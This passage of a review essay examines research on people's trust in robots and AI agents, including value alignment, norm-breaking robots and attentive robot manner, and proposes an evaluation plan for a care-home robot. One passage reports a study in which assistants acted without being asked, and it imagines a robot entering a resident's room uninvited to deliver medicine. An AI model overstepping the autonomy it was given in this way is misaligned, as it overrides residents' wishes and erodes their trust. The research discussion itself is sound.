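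The agents advised participants on entering a building to rescue a hostage. All five recommended protective gear but added different advice. An agent that valued security and self-direction, for example, advised handing the kidnapper to the police but let participants choose their equipment. After hearing from each agent, participants rated how similar its values were to their own and how much they trusted it.

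Ratings of similarity and trust had a rank correlation of 0.46. In a simple regression, perceived similarity accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust. But participants rated the agent built around their third and fourth values as more similar to them than the one built around their top two. The researchers concluded that their manipulation had failed and analysed only perceived similarity.

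That leaves a correlation between two opinions that people gave about the same agent within minutes of each other. Someone who liked an agent's advice may have rated it highly on both. Questionnaires for trust and value similarity can also overlap. For instance, the trust scale in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) includes the item "I like the robot's values", which would guarantee some correlation with value similarity. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites Mehrotra and colleagues as finding that similarity raises trust, but their experiment can't establish that.

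In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat and Shi (2023) controlled the robot's priorities directly. Students played a game in which a soldier searches 40 sites for gunmen. At each site, a robot recommended either going straight in or sending in an armoured robot first, which took about 15 seconds. The soldier lost health when meeting a gunman without protection, so the advice depended on how the robot weighed health against time.

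Each student played three missions. In one, the robot kept fixed priorities. In another, it estimated the student's priorities from their choices and adopted those priorities. In the third, it made the estimate but kept its own priorities, and the results were much the same as with the fixed robot. The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, with 30 students, the robot started with a good estimate based on earlier players. The second time, with 24 other students, it started without one.

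| Average result | Good estimate: fixed | Good estimate: adaptive | No estimate: fixed | No estimate: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust during the mission (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Trust at the end (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Choices that matched the advice (of 40) | 36.0 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on it (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 3.70 | 2.16 | 3.58 |
| Team performance (0 to 100) | 61.5 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 51.6 |

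Adapting raised trust by 0.23, a little more than one standard deviation, when the robot lacked a good estimate. When it had one, adapting made no difference to trust and slightly reduced students' intention to rely on the robot. Bhat and Shi suggest that the small adjustments made the robot seem less predictable. A care home could therefore gain most of the benefit by asking residents what they want before the robot arrives.

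Team performance did not differ significantly in either experiment, even though the score used each student's own weighting of health and time. Students had enough information to decide for themselves. This also explains why they made the recommended choice 70% of the time with a robot they distrusted, since they would often have chosen the same thing anyway.

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, used a simulation to find out when a mismatch in values matters. Let *w* be the share of weight someone gives to health, with the rest going to time. The simulation gave an injury and a delay the same basic cost, so protection is worth the delay when the chance of meeting a gunman is greater than:

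(1 − *w*) ÷ *w*

Someone who gives 70% of the weight to health and 30% to time wants protection whenever the chance of danger is above 43% (0.3 ÷ 0.7). A robot that weighs the two equally never recommends protection, because the chance would have to exceed 100%. The person and the robot rarely disagree in a safe town but often do in a dangerous one, which is where simulated trust fell.

The simulated people judged each recommendation by their own priorities, so the result partly follows from that assumption. Developers can still learn from it that a difference in values reduces trust only where it changes what the robot does. Shared values did not always preserve trust. When the robot and person were both extremely cautious, the person lost trust because the precautions often turned out to be unnecessary. The chapter also reports an experiment, but its 24 participants and results match those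 of Bhat and Shi's second experiment, so it is not a replication.

A later study with physical robots, *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025), found much less of an effect. Seventeen students and researchers chose which of two words better described a set of pictures. Two robot heads then gave their answers, and participants could change theirs. Between rounds, one robot talked about pictures in terms of human experience, such as the value of having someone to care for you, while the other mentioned only things like colours.

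Fourteen of the 17 correctly identified the "value-aware" robot, and on average they rated it as more loyal. But when it alone disagreed with them, they changed only three answers (about 3%), compared with one (1%) for the other robot. When both robots disagreed with them, they changed 23%. This does not contradict Bhat and Shi, because talking about values is not the same as sharing them. It does suggest that residents may recognise a robot's caring language without relying on the robot more, and that two machines giving the same advice could put pressure on them.

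None of this later work repeats the earlier experiments with new participants. *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025) found that agents with similar values rated each other as more trustworthy, but the agents were all language models. The best-supported claim is therefore the fairly narrow one that people trust a robot more when its advice reflects their priorities, in situations where those priorities affect the advice.

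### Robots that break social norms

For *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement*, a thesis at the University of Waterloo, Lawrence (2023) tested what happens when a robot behaves badly. Sixty people each played a scavenger hunt against Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm. Each person took turns with the robot to find objects, and believed they would earn $2 for each one they found. For half of the participants, the robot broke four norms. It rammed boxes marked "Fragile", used up part of the person's turn, made a loud noise in a laboratory where people had to be quiet, and stole a cup from the person's tray.

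| Questionnaire (range) | Robot kept to norms | Robot broke norms | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to rely on it (5 to 25) | 14.65 | 12.57 | 0.046 |
| Discomfort (6 to 30) | 11.55 | 14.80 | 0.0025 |
| Competence (5 to 25) | 18.94 | 17.87 | 0.183 |
| Warmth (5 to 25) | 13.23 | 13.30 | 0.933 |
| Enjoyment (9 to 45) | 37.58 | 35.03 | 0.042 |

The effect on discomfort is the most convincing. The effects on trust and enjoyment were only just statistically significant, and Lawrence tested several scales, which makes it more likely that some would reach significance by chance. Ratings of competence did not change significantly, perhaps because stealing a cup still shows that the robot can pick one up.

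Lawrence also measured participants' heart rate and the small changes in skin conductance that accompany arousal. Sensor faults and other problems left usable data from only 25 people. Participants whose robot broke norms had more peaks in skin conductance during those turns than when reading quietly. The group with the well-behaved robot showed no such difference. Heart-rate variability followed a similar pattern, but the result was not significant. These sensors can detect arousal but can't distinguish anger from amusement, and on video people showed more of both when the robot misbehaved.

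The main difficulty is that the robot's misbehaviour also affected who won. It often beat people by one object when it cheated, and usually lost when it did not. People may therefore have trusted it less partly because they lost the game and, apparently, $2. A version in which the robot broke norms but still lost would help show how much trust people lose because of the misbehaviour itself.

Some evidence suggests that bad behaviour damages moral trust most. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), 14 people filled in Malle and Ullman's questionnaire before and after a robot deliberately violated their trust. Moral trust fell significantly (p = 0.003), but the change in performance trust was not significant (p = 0.07). With so few people, this does not show that performance trust was unaffected.

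Breaking a norm does not always make people think less of a robot. Lawrence's review of the field describes an experiment in which people liked a robot better when it started the interaction, although people generally expect robots to let them start it. A team should therefore test the norms that matter to its own residents. Residents may welcome an unprompted greeting, but that does not give the robot permission to open the door.

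### From consultation to trust

Consulting residents about a robot's design produces deserved trust only if the team understands what they want, builds it correctly and makes sure the robot does it in practice. Any of these steps can fail, so a developer can't assume that residents will trust a robot because they helped to design it. In the Delft navigation project, for example, contradictory advice on safety margins could have led a developer to give people less room after they had asked for more.

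Consultation could also raise trust without changing the robot. Residents may feel that the home respects them, or assume that someone has acted on their comments. None of the experiments above tested this, because none compared people who had been consulted to those who had not.

A home could test whether knowing about the consultation raises trust by introducing the same robot to two randomly chosen groups of new residents and telling only one group, truthfully, that earlier residents helped write the robot's rules. If that group trusts the robot more before seeing it move, the difference comes from the information. The extra trust may be reasonable if the consultation improved the rules, but it is misplaced if the team held workshops and then kept its original design.

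A robot's manner can have a similar effect. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had 80 students search an outdoor area with a robotic dog for cubes that helped them decipher a code. A hidden researcher controlled the dog, which either found useful cubes or mostly failed to. It also either followed the student around, dancing at each success and hanging its head at each disappointment, or kept its distance and ignored them.

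The students then solved nine visual puzzles after seeing which answer the dog recommended, which was wrong on five of them in every version. Students who had worked with the attentive but incompetent dog followed its wrong answers about as often as those who had worked with a competent one. Those who had worked with the inattentive, incompetent dog followed its wrong answers less often. The pattern was stronger in the students' questionnaire answers. One student said the dog "made me feel that I could count on it".

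With only 20 students in each group, the attentive dog's advantage in the puzzles barely reached significance. Students also got no feedback on their answers, so they could not learn that the dog was often wrong. Even trust in the competent dog was misplaced, because finding cubes is poor evidence that a robot can solve abstract puzzles.

Manor and colleagues suggest that attentive gestures could help maintain a warehouse worker's trust in a robotic arm that makes occasional errors. This may be useful while the robot is learning, if the errors are harmless. If a mistake could injure someone, the gestures would make the worker less careful just when she needs to watch the arm. However, *How Voice and Helpfulness Shape Perceptions in Human-Agent Teams* (2023) describes earlier research in which the quality of an agent's advice mattered more than how human its voice sounded.

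A friendly care robot could also encourage residents to confide in it even though it passes information to staff. Zhong and Schmiedel warn that this could leave residents feeling watched. A resident who doesn't know the robot shares information may give it a high trust score, so the team should ask what she thinks happens to the things she tells it, as well as whether she likes talking to it.

### An evaluation plan

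The evaluation should start with the people the team originally consulted, including those who objected. The team can show each of them what they asked for and what the robot now does, and ask whether the two match. Someone who doesn't work for the home or the developer should do these interviews. New residents need a separate interview because they had no part in the original choices.

The team should also compare the robot's behaviour with its specification, using observers as well as logs. A short trial without mistakes can't rule out a substantial error rate. If a robot makes no mistakes in *n* independent visits, the upper limit on its error rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3 ÷ *n*. After 100 visits without a mistake, the error rate could therefore still be 3%, which at 40 visits a day would mean more than one unwanted entry daily. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about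 3,000 visits without a mistake, or 75 days.

A complaints route can reveal problems that nobody thought to test. It should lead to a named person who can stop the robot, and it has to work for people who don't use apps. A pavement robot could carry a phone number in large print. In a care home, staff could record when a resident with dementia pushes the robot away or turns her back on it. The number of complaints is hard to interpret by itself, because it may rise when residents learn that complaining works.

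Finally, the home should decide before the trial which results would lead it to change or withdraw the robot, and who will give the order. A care home might agree on rules like these with its residents:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The robot enters a room without permission | Stop visits to rooms until the team finds the cause |
| It leaves too early for residents with walking frames on more than 5% of visits | Lengthen the wait and test again with them |
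| Residents believe it can detect falls, but it cannot | Correct the explanation and check again a week later |
| More than a fifth of the residents who first accepted it now refuse it | Return to the interviews and consider withdrawal |
| Two revisions fail to fix a serious problem | Withdraw the robot |

The third response deals with too much trust, which a home that looks only for low scores would miss.

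Strict rules can interrupt a trial even when the robot rarely makes mistakes. A robot that wrongly enters a room once in 1,000 visits has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 3,000, so the first rule would almost certainly interrupt the trial. Residents may consider that reasonable for bedrooms but excessive for a lounge. If staff wait until after the first mistake to choose a rule, they will be tempted to call the mistake an exception.

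### How wishes change with use

People's trust can change within one session. In Bhat and Shi's second experiment, trust in the fixed robot averaged 0.42 over a mission of at most 25 minutes but ended at 0.33. In the first experiment, where the robot's priorities already suited most students, trust in it averaged 0.73 and ended at 0.81.

The timing of mistakes may matter too. Manor and colleagues cite research in which errors early in an interaction caused a lasting loss of trust. They also cite a study in which trust fell more sharply when a robot that had performed well became unreliable than when a robot had performed poorly throughout. A short, successful trial could therefore raise residents' expectations and make later failures more disappointing.

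Evidence from software assistants suggests that trust can be hard to restore after an assistant oversteps. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, gave 30 people scenarios about assistants that act without being asked. Trust fell sharply after an assistant misjudged a single time how much to do on its own, even when it did the task correctly. Trust did not always recover when the assistant returned to the right level of independence. A robot that opens a resident's door to bring her medicine on time might lose her trust in a similar way, though reading about an assistant is very different from living with a robot.

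There is much less evidence about how people's wishes change over months. Lawrence's review, which covers research up to February 2023, calls for more studies of repeated and long-term interaction. The Stockholm study of delivery robots may help fill this gap for pavements, but it will provide little evidence about whether a care-home resident who wanted the robot to wait at her door still wants this after a year.

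If the resident now lets the robot come straight in, she may have learned that it is harmless, getting to the door may have become painful as her health declined, or she may have given up objecting. The home can offer her the original setting again for a week and then ask which she prefers. By then, the robot's novelty should no longer affect her answer much. If she is relieved to have the original setting back, her silence did not mean she agreed to the change.

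The home could repeat its main questions after a month, after six months, and whenever a resident has a fall, moves rooms or becomes much more ill. The home should tell the resident before changing the robot's behaviour. Bhat and Shi's first experiment suggests that even well-meant adjustments can make people less willing to rely on a robot. A resident who has learned to expect the robot to knock and wait needs to know if that will change.
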